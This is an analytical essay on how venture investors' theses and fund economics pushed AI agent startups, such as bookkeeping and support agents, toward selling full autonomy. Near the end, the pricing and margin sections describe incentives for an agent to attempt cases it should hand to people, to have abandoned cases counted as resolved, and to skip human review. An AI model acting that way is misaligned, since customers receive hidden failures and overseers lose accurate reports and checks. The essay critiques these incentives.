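# How venture incentives pushed agent products toward greater autonomy

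## What is an autonomous agent product, and what does venture capital need from one?

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal over several steps by using tools such as a web browser, a code editor or a company's accounting software. A chatbot can answer a question about an unpaid invoice, while an agent can find the invoice, write to the customer and record the payment when it arrives. Between 2023 and 2026, many startups that had sold AI as a helper for trained professionals began to sell agents that they said did the whole job. Venture investors financed many of these companies and wrote openly about the wages their agents might replace. It is harder to establish whether investors' expectations caused the change, because customer demand, better models and competition may also have contributed.

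Researchers define "agent" differently. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) set four tests instead of adding another definition. An agent had to work with little oversight, pursue a broad goal by making at least three tool calls on its own, change something in its surroundings, and handle vague instructions across related tasks. Of the 30 widely used systems that passed, 24 came out or gained major agentic features in 2024 or 2025. The index excludes products for a single trade, such as law, but many startups sell such products, so the looser definition above is more useful here.

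### One task, two products

The accounting firm GMA CPA describes closing the books as the monthly job of making a company's records agree with its bank statements, what customers owe it and what it owes suppliers. Someone has to import the month's transactions, match them to bank and card accounts, categorize each one, enter the payroll, prepare the financial statements and check the result.

Software can help with this while an accountant stays in charge. *AI Is Reshaping Accounting Jobs by Doing the “Boring” Stuff* (Murray, 2025) describes a study by Jung Ho Choi of Stanford and Chloe Xie of MIT, who surveyed 277 accountants and examined task records from 79 small and mid-sized firms that used AI tools. The tools took over repetitive work such as classifying transactions. Senior accountants stepped in when the software's confidence dropped, while junior staff were more likely to accept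 answers it had flagged as uncertain. Accountants who used AI finished monthly statements 7.5 days sooner than those who did not, though some of that gap may reflect which accountants choose to use it. This kind of product is an assistant, or copilot, sold to a professional who directs it, checks its output and is responsible for the result.

The bookkeeping company Pilot (2026) sells the same task in another form. In February 2026 it announced AI Accountant, a product for business owners. Pilot says the system runs everything from setting up a new client to the monthly close "with zero human intervention". The owner gets finished books without needing an accountant to operate the software. Investors call such a product an autopilot. In *Services*, an essay for founders, Julien Bek of the venture firm Sequoia Capital writes, "A copilot sells the tool. An autopilot sells the work." Sequoia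 has a stake in this view as a venture firm, and it has also invested in Pilot.

Bek's distinction covers who pays and for what, but not how much human work happens out of the customer's sight. A company could sell finished bookkeeping and employ fifty accountants to correct the software, and the customer would still be buying the work. Judging how autonomous a product is also requires knowing what the agent does without a person.

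### Five levels of autonomy

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) provides a scale for that question. It defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement, and it names each level after the role left to the user. The scale builds on earlier ones for remote-controlled undersea work and self-driving cars. Others have since adopted it, including the AI Agent Index and the *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which grades the risk of agents that companies build for their own use.

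Feng and colleagues illustrate all five levels with a single request from a user who wants help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

| Level | User's role | What the agent does with the request | Examples, as of June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | Suggests search queries and summarizes pages while the user plans and runs the research | Microsoft Copilot, ChatGPT Canvas |
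| L2 | Collaborator | Drafts a plan for the user to edit, then does its share; the user can take over its work at any point | OpenAI Operator |
| L3 | Consultant | Does most of the research and asks which literature to explore; the user can request changes but cannot take over | Gemini Deep Research, Replit Agent |
| L4 | Approver | Works alone until it needs a password or a sign-off, for instance on the format of the report | Devin, Manus |
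| L5 | Observer | Delivers the finished report; the user can read the activity log or switch the agent off | Voyager, The AI Scientist |

In mid-2025, Feng and colleagues gave two examples of L5, the top of their scale, and both were research projects. They placed two heavily promoted commercial products, Devin and Manus, just below it. L5 is a stricter standard than "fully autonomous" suggests in advertising. The user of an L5 agent can intervene only by switching it off. Pilot calls its AI Accountant fully autonomous, but businesses can review and adjust its entries.

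The sales categories also don't line up neatly with the levels. Pilot has a second product, Meridian, for accounting firms. According to Meridian's *AI month-end close for accounting firms*, the accountants start from completed books and a list of exceptions, apply their judgment, and approve the result before the client sees it. This resembles L4, but the customer is a professional who answers for the output, which makes Meridian an assistant in the commercial sense. A company can therefore make an agent much more autonomous without taking the further step of selling to the professional's client instead of the professional.

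### Autonomy as a decision

All five versions of the example use the same model, tools and computer, but differ in when the agent has to stop, ask or hand over. Feng and colleagues conclude that autonomy is a design decision that a developer can make separately from the agent's capability. A highly capable agent runs at a low level of autonomy if its developer makes it consult the user before every action, and a weak one can run unattended on a simple, narrow job. They also distinguish autonomy from agency, which they define as the capacity to form and carry out an intention. Agency depends heavily on tools. An agent that can use only a calculator but runs all day in the background has little agency and high autonomy.

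Pilot's two products look like a case of this in practice. Pilot says Meridian runs on the technology it has used to serve thousands of its clients. The company sells business owners a monthly close with nobody in the loop, and sells accounting firms one with an accountant's approval built in. The difference in customers is a better explanation for this than a difference in what the models can do, which is unlikely to be the reason.

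Other researchers tie autonomy more closely to capability. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a review of competing definitions, contrasts Feng and colleagues with Morris and colleagues, who expect higher levels of autonomy to arrive as AI becomes more capable. It also notes that most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks. The test that Feng and colleagues propose gives some support to the view that autonomy is tied to capability. A tester first runs the agent on a set of tasks with no help, then gradually adds user involvement until the agent reaches a chosen accuracy. The least involvement needed to reach that accuracy determines the agent's level. A better model would need less help, so it would earn a higher level with no change in the agent's design.

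*Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) takes a position between the two that seems right: an assessment of capability should inform how much autonomy an agent may have, but not determine it. Capability limits which levels of autonomy work well for a given task, but the developer chooses the level and can choose one that the agent cannot sustain. The case for venture influence depends on that choice. If capability determined autonomy, investors could have changed how fast agents arrived but would have had little effect on what kind of product they became.

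### What a venture fund needs

A venture capital firm raises money from outside investors, known as limited partners, and puts it into young companies in exchange for shares. The money is held in a fund with a fixed life, usually ten years according to Nanda (2020), *Financing “Tough Tech” Innovation*. The firm invests over the first few years and must then turn its shares into cash, which it can do when a larger company buys the startup or the startup lists on a stock exchange. A fund that finished raising money in 2023 would need to do this by about 2033, or perhaps a few years later.

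Investors also pay in stages. Nanda describes each funding round as an experiment in which the startup gets enough money to reach a milestone, and investors then decide whether to keep funding it. They watch most closely for product-market fit, the point at which customers clearly want the product. A startup that reaches it early can raise its next round at a much higher valuation, so its first backers give up less of their ownership, while a startup that misses it may get no more money. Founders therefore have to persuade investors repeatedly, often well before the product is finished.

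The uneven distribution of returns shapes investors' taste the most. Nanda writes that even at the most successful firms, over half of investments fail entirely, and most of the return comes from one or two winners that were hard to pick in advance. Jackson and Strebulaev (2026), in *Human Capital in Venture Capital*, cite a fund in which about 8% of the investments produced about 55% of the gross returns. In their own data on American venture capitalists, the top 5% of individuals account for about 90% of net profits.

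A company that does well in a small market cannot make up for that many failures. Investors therefore care about the total addressable market (TAM), the yearly spending that a product could in principle capture. Bek's example in the Sequoia essay is again the monthly close. A company might pay $10,000 a year for accounting software and $120,000 for the accountant who uses it, so a product that competes for the accountant's pay has a market twelve times as large. Sequoia Capital counts all spending on labor in a category, in-house and outsourced, as the addressable market for autopilots. The thesis that companies will pay for software out of their wage budgets is called service-as-software. Sequoia's figure shows what an investor hoped for, but it is poor evidence of what an autopilot will earn, because Sequoia gains if founders and later investors believe the thesis, and a customer who replaces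 a $120,000 accountant will presumably expect to pay less than $120,000.

Investors also weigh more than market size when choosing investments. Gompers, Gornall and colleagues (2019) surveyed 885 venture capitalists at 681 firms for *How do venture capitalists make decisions?*, before the present wave of agents. Among the firms, 68% called the market an important factor, against 95% for the management team, and 47% ranked the team first. The average firm looks at 200 companies a year and invests in four, so founders have a strong reason to describe the largest market they can defend.

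### Four possible causes

The first possible explanation is investors' expectations. If they drove the move to autonomy, venture-funded startups should have made their products more autonomous than established companies or firms that grow on their own revenue did, even when all of them used the same models. The shift should have happened mostly around fundraising, and after investors turned their attention to labor budgets. Startups should also have favored occupations with large payrolls, including some where agents were not yet dependable, because founders pitch the size of the market before they discuss the product's error rate.

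If demand from users and buyers drove the push toward autonomy, the evidence would be different. Sellers would respond to that demand with or without outside investors, and customers would ask for the products before they were built. The products would take on tasks that people most want to be rid of, cannot find staff for, or already outsource. But users and buyers may disagree. An accountant who works with an agent and the business owner who pays for the bookkeeping have different reasons to want a person involved, so evidence about what one wants does not show what the other wants.

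The simplest explanation for greater autonomy is that models improved until agents could do long tasks, and products followed. If so, autonomy should rise soon after each advance in the underlying models, in products from large software companies and unfunded open-source projects as well as startups. It should also appear first in the tasks where models first become dependable, regardless of how much employers spend on wages for those tasks. Evidence that sellers promised full autonomy well before their agents could deliver it, or that products stayed at a low level of autonomy long after the models had improved, would count against this explanation.

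If competition between sellers drives autonomy, companies should copy each other's claims. Once one company advertises an agent that needs no supervision, its rivals have to match the claim or explain why they will not, and even established firms that do not need venture money would feel this pressure. Launches should come in bursts, in crowded categories, shortly after a rival's announcement. Startups also compete with the companies that make the models, so a startup that sells a thin tool on top of someone else's model has reason to move toward delivering finished work before the model's maker offers the same tool as a feature.

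These causes can operate together, and Bek's essay appeals to all four. It cites the size of labor spending, the ease of swapping one outside contractor for another, models that have recently become good enough, and the danger of competing with the next version of Claude. Coding agents fit all four explanations, because programmers are expensive, models write code well, many programmers welcomed the help, and the field is crowded, so their success does little to separate the causes. Better evidence would come from cases where the explanations predict different outcomes, such as an occupation with a huge payroll and unreliable agents, a task that agents do well but few people earn a living from, or two companies with the same model and different sources of funding.

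## What did investors say they were paying for?

Venture investors were urging founders to sell finished work less than a year after ChatGPT came out. Sarah Tavel, a partner at the venture firm Benchmark, made this case in *AI startups: Sell work, not software* (Tavel, 2023). For 25 years, she wrote, business software vendors had sold tools that made employees more productive and charged for each employee who used them, an arrangement known as per-seat pricing. A tool that makes a paralegal 10% faster is worth roughly a tenth of a paralegal's pay to the law firm, and the vendor can charge only part of that. Tavel thought startups could now do the paralegal's task themselves and charge for the result. Torstensson (2023) shared the post that August in *Sell doing the job instead of selling software licenses*, agreeing that the work would probably pay much better than software and would be harder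 to deliver.

Tavel's example was EvenUp, a startup that serves personal injury lawyers. Before negotiating with an insurer, these lawyers need a demand package that summarizes the case, adds up the medical costs and lost wages, and recommends a settlement. EvenUp sold law firms the finished packages rather than a program for drafting them. Tavel put the productivity gain at 95%, compared with 10% for a drafting program. As a rough test for similar openings, she suggested that founders check whether outsourcing firms abroad already did the task.

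Tavel explained why selling work suited startups in particular in an early 2024 podcast interview with Hoffman, *Sarah Tavel, Benchmark Capital GP*. Established software companies could add a copilot to products that customers already used, so a new company needed a market where that advantage counted for less. She had heard founders promise to go from 20% automation to 80% over time, but she thought it did not work that way. She said a company selling work should automate at least 80% of it from the outset, though she was unsure of the exact threshold. An investor who applies this test will prefer the more automated of two startups even if customers are equally happy with both. EvenUp, Tavel's own model case, still had its own people check the quality of its documents.

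### Counting wages as a market

Another venture firm, Foundation Capital, valued the opportunity at $4.6 trillion in its April 2024 article *AI leads a service as software paradigm shift*. As an illustration, the article noted that Salesforce, one of the most successful software companies, had revenue of $35 billion a year, while companies worldwide spent $1.1 trillion a year on salaries for sales and marketing staff, the kind of workers who use its product.

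Later that summer the firm used the same total to answer David Cahn of Sequoia, who had estimated that the AI industry needed another $600 billion a year in revenue to justify its investment. Foundation Capital's *The AI Hype* replied that "AI automates the whole job", so AI companies could draw on salaries and outsourcing contracts as well as software budgets. The argument depended on that claim about autonomy, because employers would still have to pay many of those salaries if AI did only part of each job.

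By the end of 2024 the argument had become advice to founders. Foundation Capital's *A System of Agents brings service as software to life* told them to move beyond software budgets and "tap workforce spend". The firm explained that customers can book agents as a personnel cost when the agents can complete a whole task, and that nearly every company has a personnel budget. None of the other texts links autonomy to money as directly. Yet the firm also wrote that the most transformative products would collaborate with human teams, and it had noted in April that people still spot-checked work as routine as invoice processing.

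Alex Rampell of the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) made a similar case in August 2024. *Input Coffee, Output Code* (Rampell, 2024) described older business software as a digitized filing cabinet. It stored a company's records, but people still had to look them up and act on them, so an accounting department needed as many accountants as before. Rampell argued that AI could now act on the records itself. Rampell compared the $300 billion a year that companies spend on enterprise software with a white-collar labor market of "many, many trillions". On this view, it would become worth entering trades whose software budgets had been too small to support a large company, because labor was their main cost.

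Rampell hedged this more than the headline comparison suggests. He wrote that software companies would charge for AI that would "replace or augment" the people who used their products, but that white-collar work would not end. Some of his examples involve work that nobody was available to do. When mortgage rates fell in 2021, for instance, lenders needed brokers, but the demand ended before new ones could finish training.

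A year later, Rampell made the argument to a16z's limited partners, the people whose money the firm invests. In the opening minutes of *Software is Eating Labor*, a talk at the firm's 2025 summit for them, he compared the labor market with the software market. Like the firm's posts for founders, the talk was partly promotional, but it shows that the thesis was part of how a large venture firm explained itself to its backers. Presenting the thesis to backers gives a firm a reason to look for companies that fit it.

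### Bek's plan for an autopilot

Julien Bek's March 2026 essay for Sequoia Capital turned these ideas into a plan for building a company. It starts from the risk that the next model will make a startup's tool redundant. If the startup closes its customers' books instead of selling them a bookkeeping tool, a better model lowers its costs and improves its work, and the customers still need their books closed.

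Bek also generalizes from the comparison between an accountant's pay and accounting software, saying that six dollars go to services for every dollar that goes to software. To decide which services to target first, Bek divides professional work into "intelligence" and "judgement". Intelligence means following rules, however complex they are. Medical billing, for example, is largely a matter of translating doctors' notes into codes from a standard set of about 70,000. Judgement rests on experience and taste, as in deciding which feature a software company should build next. Bek thinks AI can already do most of the intelligence work in software engineering by itself, and leaves the judgement to people for now.

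Within intelligence work, founders should begin with tasks that companies already outsource. These customers have accepted that outsiders can do the job, have a budget for it, and are used to paying for a result. They can also switch suppliers without the reorganization that replacing employees would require. Crosby, a legal startup, began with nondisclosure agreements for this reason. Once established, a startup can expand into work that companies do in-house and that takes more judgment.

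That expansion depends on the last step in Bek's argument, the prediction that "today's judgement will become tomorrow's intelligence" as AI companies collect data on what good decisions look like. Bek offers no evidence for this prediction, but it matters a great deal to the valuation because the essay describes in-house work as the long-term market and outsourced work only as a way to enter it.

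Bek also says that copilots were the right product until recently because the models were not ready for more. Tavel had recommended selling the work two and a half years earlier, so at least some investors wanted autopilots before the models could support them in most fields. This is evidence against the idea that products simply followed what models could do. It is weaker evidence about what startups did, since Bek reports that the fastest-growing AI companies of 2025 still sold copilots. Tavel, like Bek, was also reacting to competition, so it is hard to separate the effect of investors' expectations from that of competitive pressure.

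### How the trillions add up

Foundation Capital reached $4.6 trillion by adding $2.3 trillion in global salaries for sales and marketing, software engineering, security and human resources to $2.3 trillion in spending on outsourced IT and business services. The firm attributes the second amount to the research company Gartner. But the same essay cites Gartner figures that show IT services at $1.5 trillion in 2024 and reaching $2.3 trillion only in 2028, with business process services reaching $303 billion by 2027. Spending on both in 2024 would have been about $1.8 trillion at most, so the total appears to mix current salaries with a forecast. The two amounts may also overlap, because the salary figure covers more than 30 million software engineers and data scientists worldwide, some of whom presumably work for the outsourcing companies whose fees are counted in the second amount.

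The firm has also described the period inconsistently. In 2024 it wrote of $4.6 trillion "in the next five years". *The $4.6T Services-as-Software opportunity* (Garg and Gupta, 2025), the firm's one-year review of its thesis, called it the amount companies spend each year. The annual reading fits the components better, but it means the figure measures what customers already spend, not how much of that a startup could win.

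Bek's essay lists ten markets that add up to between $1.1 trillion and $1.4 trillion. Management consulting, which Bek describes as mostly judgment, accounts for more than a quarter of that. Some entries cover only outsourced work in the United States, while others give no region, though Bek calls the list illustrative. Bek gives no source for the six-to-one ratio, but other investors have started to rely on it. *The Rise of AI-Native Services* (Jenkins, 2026), an essay for the venture firm Alumni Ventures, repeats the ratio and cites Bek for it, but changes what the six dollars are spent on from services to "people and services", a much larger category.

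The largest of these estimates came from PitchBook, which sells data and research to investors. Its July 2026 report, *Machine Economy Rising* (Yang, 2026), put global spending on knowledge workers at $50 trillion a year and on software at $1.4 trillion. The table compares these figures with the others.

| Source | Software spending per year | Labor or services spending per year | Labor or services per dollar of software | Basis given |
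|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rampell | $300 billion | "Many, many trillions" | Not stated | None |
| Garg and Gupta | $200 billion | $4.6 trillion | $23 | Salaries in four functions, plus outsourced services |
| Sequoia Capital | Not stated | Not stated | $6 | None |
| Yang | $1.4 trillion | $50 trillion | $36 | None |

Differing definitions explain some of the spread. Garg and Gupta, for example, count only software sold by subscription, and Yang counts knowledge workers of every kind. Estimates of the same opportunity that range from 6:1 to 36:1 are still too far apart to use in valuing a company. They all show that labor is a much larger market than software, which nobody disputes.

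Yang goes further than the others and estimates how much of this work agents do. Yang puts the software and labor spending exposed to AI at about $20 trillion and says agents carry out roughly 1% of it, or $200 billion. The note does not show how Yang arrived at either number. It also cites Forsy, a startup that works on agents, which estimates that they add $36 billion in value a year. Forsy subtracts the contributions of people and other software as well as the agents' running costs, so its figure should be lower. But its data imply that those running costs are around $10 billion a year, while Yang estimates that the industry will spend $80 billion to $100 billion on running agents in 2026. Either these numbers cover very different sets of agents or some of them are badly wrong.

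The 1% is therefore a guess, but even Yang, who expects a market worth trillions, thinks agents have barely touched the spending that investors were counting. Yang also scored 40 agent products on PitchBook's own five-point autonomy scale, which differs from the L1 to L5 scale. A product at 3 needs a person's approval for important actions, and one at 4 runs for long periods while people mainly monitor it. The products averaged 3.2. Yang concluded that they were working as supervised assistants that handled part of a workflow, though companies sell some of them as replacements for sales and support staff.

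### A wage bill is not revenue

Even if agents took over all of this work, their sellers would not collect the full wages, because customers would expect to pay less for agents than for people. How much less depends on competition, which can push the price down toward a seller's computing and staff costs. A better model helps each seller separately, as Bek argues, but a rival can usually rent the same model and pass the savings on to customers. In 2023, Tavel warned founders against providing a service that "gets all the margin squeezed away".

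F-Prime Capital's *How much labor spend will AI capture?* works through the effect for a company that spends $100 million a year on customer support. About $40 million typically goes to management, technology and other fixed costs, leaving $60 million for the people who deal with customers. If agents handle 75% of those conversations, which F-Prime considers possible but optimistic, they replace $45 million of labor. But vendors often charge about $1 for an interaction that costs $5 to $10 when a person handles it, so their revenue would be $4.5 million to $9 million, at most 9% of the original budget.

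F-Prime concludes that AI can generally reach 10% to 20% of labor spending, although its own example supports a smaller share. It expects software spending to double or triple as a result, which would be excellent for software companies but far less than the tenfold to thirtyfold expansion it attributes to the headlines. F-Prime is a venture investor and has no obvious motive to understate the market.

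The investor Tomasz Tunguz reported much higher prices in *observations about agent pricing* in 2026, with some agents selling for 75%, 85% or even 100% of a comparable salary in fields where employers could not find enough people. Tunguz names no companies, does not say how many agents sold at these prices, and expects sellers to avoid price competition only "in the short term". Where agents help existing staff, sellers capture the pay of the next person the customer would have hired, not the pay of a large part of the team. Both accounts could be right, because several vendors compete to sell support agents, while an early seller in a field with a labor shortage may have neither rivals nor job applicants to undercut it.

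Spending records give some idea of how low the price could go. *Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) used data from Ramp, the expense-management company where Stevens works, to track spending until the third quarter of 2025 by businesses that had hired freelancers through sites such as Upwork and Fiverr before ChatGPT's release. It compared the firms that had relied on freelancers most with those that had relied on them least. For each dollar they cut from freelance sites, the heaviest users spent only three cents more on OpenAI and Anthropic. The next group spent 30 cents more, and Stevens thinks the true figure lies somewhere between.

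The study covers a small, easily automated part of the labor market, and the heaviest users of freelancers were already behaving somewhat differently from lighter users before ChatGPT. It leaves out spending on Google and Microsoft models and the cost of any engineers a company may need to make AI useful. It also counts payments to model makers but not to startups that build on their models, so it is closer to a measure of computing costs than of the price of an autopilot. If customers can get the work done for close to that cost, a startup will struggle to charge nearly as much as a worker's wage.

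Stevens's data also give a reason to doubt that AI companies' revenue comes mainly from the labor they replace. Between late 2021 and the third quarter of 2025, freelance sites' share of these firms' spending fell from 0.66% to 0.14%, while the share going to OpenAI and Anthropic rose from nothing to 2.85%. The money saved on freelancers could not account for even a fifth of that increase. Some of the rest may have come from salaries, which the study does not track.

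### Second thoughts

Investors began to revise the thesis in 2025, mostly by admitting how much human effort it took to deploy agents. Garg and Gupta wrote that thousands of startups were now pitching agents "to replace human workers", including AI accountants and AI paralegals. But reliable results required extensive customization. Vendors sent engineers to spend weeks in a customer's offices learning exceptions that weren't in any manual, and a failed trial could waste all of that work. Garg and Gupta treated the effort as a competitive advantage because rivals would struggle to copy it, but they still described the prize as $4.6 trillion.

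A sharper objection appeared in a16z's own newsletter in July 2026. Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘You just hired a million bad employees’*, describes an essay by George Sivulka, the founder of the AI company Hebbia, who wrote that "for the first time in history, humans are cheaper than software." Sivulka blamed customers more than models. Few employees could explain a task clearly enough for an agent, so agents ran up large bills correcting themselves. His remedy was better management, which fits poorly with a product that is supposed to work without people. Sivulka expected well-managed AI to become cheaper than people at scale, though he has a commercial interest in that view because Hebbia sells AI to large companies. His account still weakens the original thesis, because if running an agent costs nearly as much as employing a person, its seller can charge a full wage and keep very little of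 it.

In public, a16z has also put more weight on AI that helps workers. In *The “AI Job Apocalypse” Is a Complete Fantasy*, George (2026) argued that fears of permanent mass unemployment wrongly assume a fixed amount of work to be done. George noted that executives on earnings calls mentioned AI that assists workers about eight times as often as AI that replaces them. This does not strictly contradict Rampell, since agents could take over many tasks while the economy created other jobs. Rampell was also speaking to investors in the firm's funds, while George was writing for people worried about employment. But a company that uses AI to help staff it keeps must still pay them, so it cannot spend their wages on the AI. George also says that the price of cognition is collapsing, which is a good reason to expect agents to sell for much less than the salaries investors have been adding up.

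Despite this, the thesis was still current in the autumn of 2026. Jenkins restated it in September with few reservations, describing companies that turn existing spending on services into software revenue while each result takes "progressively less human labor". An investor who values a startup on that basis may accept people checking the agent's work at first, but will treat them as a cost the company has promised to reduce.

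## How does an investor's expectation change what a startup builds?

Venture capitalists' expectations can influence the design of a startup's product in four ways. Investors choose which startups get money. Founders who want another round have to show results that investors value. A startup that hopes to be paid from customers' labor budgets has to change how it charges. The profit margin its investors expect limits how many people it can employ to check an agent's work.

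### The arithmetic of a large fund

Suppose a venture firm raises a $500 million fund and aims to return three times that amount, or $1.5 billion. If the fund owns 10% of each company when it sells its shares, those companies must be worth $15 billion in total. Most of a successful fund's return comes from one or two investments. If a single company supplied the whole return and buyers valued it at ten times its yearly sales, it would need yearly sales of $1.5 billion.

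Suppose a startup sells to 100,000 businesses, each of which spends $10,000 a year on accounting software and $120,000 on an accountant, the figures in an example from Sequoia Capital. The software market is worth $1 billion a year, so even a monopoly would fall short of investors' expectations. The accountants' work is worth $12 billion a year, and an eighth of that would be enough.

The result depends heavily on price. Bret Taylor, co-founder of the customer-service agent company Sierra, made the investors' case to founders in Sequoia Capital's *How AI is Reinventing Software Business Models*. But he described the opportunity as selling something valuable for about a tenth of what it costs now. At a tenth of the accountant's pay, the $12 billion market shrinks to $1.2 billion, and the fund misses its target again unless the low price attracts new customers. To meet the target, a company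 serving half of the 100,000 businesses would have to charge each of them $30,000, a quarter of the accountant's pay.

The sales a startup needs also depend on the size of its investors' fund. When Gompers and colleagues surveyed venture capitalists in 2015 and 2016, the median fund was $120 million. A fund of that size needs a company with sales of only $360 million, or 36% of the market for the software. The pressure to go after spending on wages should be greatest at large venture firms, and a startup with smaller backers could make them a good return by selling an assistant.

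The way venture capitalists are paid adds to the pressure. They typically receive 2% of a fund's assets each year and 20% of its profits, according to *Venture Predation* (Wansley and Weinstein, 2023). On a $500 million fund, that is about $10 million a year however the fund performs, and another $200 million if it triples its money. They also have only five or six years between investing in a startup and selling their shares, so a company that would take fifteen years to reach $1.5 billion in sales is of little use to them.

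### Which startups get the money

Investors can push an industry toward autonomy by choosing which startups to fund, even if no founder changes plans. If one team wants to build an assistant for insurance brokers and another wants to replace the brokers, funding only the second team changes which product reaches customers.

Y Combinator, which backs very early-stage startups, publishes lists of ideas it wants founders to pursue. In 2026 it asked for "AI-native service companies" (UrbanGeekz, 2026). Gustaf Alströmer of Y Combinator gave much the same reasons as Bek and proposed that a startup should become an insurance broker instead of selling a tool for insurance brokerage. Applicants that season had a reason to describe their companies in those terms.

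A published wish list is still weak evidence of what investors fund. Y Combinator says in its *Requests for Startups* that the ideas represent only a fraction of the companies it backs and that applicants don't need to follow them. In the winter 2027 list, Brad Flora also asks for companies that hire capable people without credentials and use AI to help them do specialist work in fields such as taxes and medical billing. These companies would keep a person involved in each job, but they could still sell finished work and be just as interested in labor budgets, so a startup doesn't need to build an autonomous agent to pursue money now spent on wages.

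The survey by Gompers and colleagues also suggests that investors give founders some freedom over the product. The market ranked well behind the team, and also behind the business model, which 83% of firms called important, and the product, at 74%. An investor betting mainly on the founders may be happy for them to build an assistant. However, market size can still decide which teams investors compare, despite its lower rank, if they first turn away every startup whose market looks too small.

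### What founders promise next

*Risk-Seeking Governance* (Broughman and Wansley, 2023) reports that a round of funding usually gives a startup enough cash for 12 to 24 months. AI companies now have to reach their milestones sooner. Among companies that the venture firm a16z had recently considered, the median startup selling to businesses passed $2 million in annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of its current subscriptions, within its first year of sales (Moore and Andrusko, 2025, *What “Working” Means in the Era of AI Apps*). It raised its Series A, usually the first large round, nine months after it began charging customers. Reaching $1 million in the first year used to be a common benchmark for that round, but a16z now puts it below the median. The typical startup is presumably slower, since these companies had already caught a leading investor's attention.

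Nine months may be too short to learn whether an agent is dependable. An agent that closes a company's books could put the same expense in the wrong category every month, and no one might notice until an accountant prepares the tax return. By then, the startup that makes the agent may have raised its next round based on its growth. Startups that charge per task often report run-rate revenue, which projects recent revenue over a full year. That figure includes revenue from tasks the agent got wrong.

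Investors know that founders' forecasts are unreliable. In the survey by Gompers and colleagues, investors said that fewer than 30% of their companies met their projections, and 31% of early-stage investors did not forecast cash flows at all. Their most important consideration in valuing a startup was the exit, when they could sell their shares. An early investor can therefore make money from an agent that still needs supervision, as long as later investors expect the supervision to end.

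Wansley and Weinstein studied an extreme case of this, the ride-hailing company Uber. Uber raised about $24 billion from private investors, used it to subsidize fares and drivers' pay, and lost at least $3 billion in each of the three years before it went public. Wansley and Weinstein argue that venture capitalists and founders can profit from such a strategy even if the company never recovers its losses, because they can sell their shares to people who believe it will. They call the strategy "venture predation" when the low prices are meant to drive out rivals.

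The theory only partly applies to agent startups, because a startup would struggle to drive out rivals that can rent the same models. Its point about timing still applies. A startup may lose money because people check most of its agent's work, but its shares can still be expensive if buyers believe the checking will soon be unnecessary. The early backers can sell before the buyers find out whether that was true.

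Founders have more to lose than investors if the plan fails. Suppose a founder with 20% of a startup can build an assistant that is certain to make the company worth $200 million, or an autopilot that has a one-in-ten chance of making it worth $5 billion and will otherwise leave it worthless. The company would be worth more on average with the autopilot, at $500 million, but the founder might still prefer a guaranteed $40 million to a 90% chance of nothing. A fund that owns shares in thirty such companies would want all of them to build autopilots because, if their outcomes were independent, it would have a 96% chance of at least one success.

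Broughman and Wansley argue that venture capitalists close this gap with an implicit bargain. Founders agree to take large risks, and in return investors let them sell some shares early, keep their jobs when the company struggles, or find a comfortable new position if it fails. Investors also usually have the right to recover their money before founders receive anything, which makes a modest sale less attractive to founders. Their examples of risky strategies include growing so fast that a startup releases unfinished products and neglects compliance. Selling an agent as autonomous before it can work alone would fit that description.

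Broughman and Wansley's theory predates the current agents, and its prominent examples are companies such as Uber and WeWork. They developed it partly to explain why venture capitalists were monitoring founders less than they used to, so it doesn't portray investors as close supervisors of product design. If they are right, investors' influence comes mostly from what they reward, and searching for instructions from them to remove human approval would miss most of it.

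### Charging for finished work

Per-seat pricing makes little sense for a product that reduces the number of employees. *The Digital Payroll* (Watson, Rowand and Sarracino, 2026) gives the example of Intercom, which sells a customer-support agent called Fin. If Fin allowed a customer to cut its support team from 1,000 people to 200, and Intercom charged per employee, it would lose most of its revenue from that customer just when Fin was most useful. Intercom instead uses outcome-based pricing, charging $0.99 for each request Fin resolves. Its competitor HubSpot charges $0.50 per resolved request.

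Outcome-based pricing can make a vendor's revenue depend directly on autonomy. Taylor said in the talk for Sequoia Capital that Sierra's typical customer pays an agreed rate when the agent resolves a case by itself and nothing when it passes the case to a person. This rewards reliability, because Sierra isn't paid for unsolved problems, but it also means Sierra isn't paid when the agent correctly passes a case to a person.

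Suppose a resolved case earns the vendor $1 and the agent has a 60% chance of handling the next one correctly. Passing it to a person earns nothing. Leaving aside computing costs, an attempt brings in 60 cents on average, minus 40% of the cost of a wrong answer to the vendor. The vendor does better by letting the agent try unless a wrong answer costs more than $1.50. If the only penalty is that the customer doesn't pay for that case, the vendor earns the most by having the agent attempt every case.

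The incentive is worse when a failed case can be mistaken for a resolved one. Someone who gives up on a support agent may stop replying, just like someone whose problem is solved. If the contract counts both as resolved, the vendor earns $1 from each. The company buying the agent can protect itself by demanding a penalty when a case has to be reopened, or by paying a small fee for a justified handover to a human. The effect of outcome-based pricing on autonomy therefore depends on how the contract defines the outcome and what happens when the agent is wrong.

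Defining the outcome is often difficult. Watson and colleagues mention software that helps merchants contest disputed card payments, where the vendor may wait weeks to learn whether a dispute succeeded. They also report an objection from Parloa, another company that sells customer-service agents, that if an agent improves and handles a call in four minutes instead of eight, a fixed price per result lets the vendor keep the entire saving.

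Few buyers appear to want this kind of contract. Watson and colleagues cite an early 2026 survey of software vendors' business partners by the investment bank Piper Sandler. Only 7% favored outcome-based pricing, while 37% favored a hybrid of subscription and usage charges. Watson and colleagues work for Activant, an investment firm that backed a billing-software company, so they benefit when vendors find pricing complicated. Still, the survey suggests that outcome-based pricing directly affects a fairly small part of the market. A vendor that charges a fixed subscription feels both effects only indirectly, when customers decide whether to renew.

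### What human review does to the margin

Parloa's objection also applies to human review. A vendor that charges a fixed price for finished work keeps the money it saves by leaving some of that work unchecked. Suppose a task sells for $5, computing costs $1, and human review costs $3. Suppose also that 5% of tasks fail without review and a reviewer catches and fixes every failure. The gross margin is the share of the price left after these direct costs.

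| Share of tasks reviewed | Direct cost per task | Gross margin | Failures reaching customers per 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | $4.00 | 20% | 0 |
| Half | $2.50 | 50% | 25 |
| One in three | $2.00 | 60% | 33 |
| One in ten | $1.30 | 74% | 45 |
| None | $1.00 | 80% | 50 |

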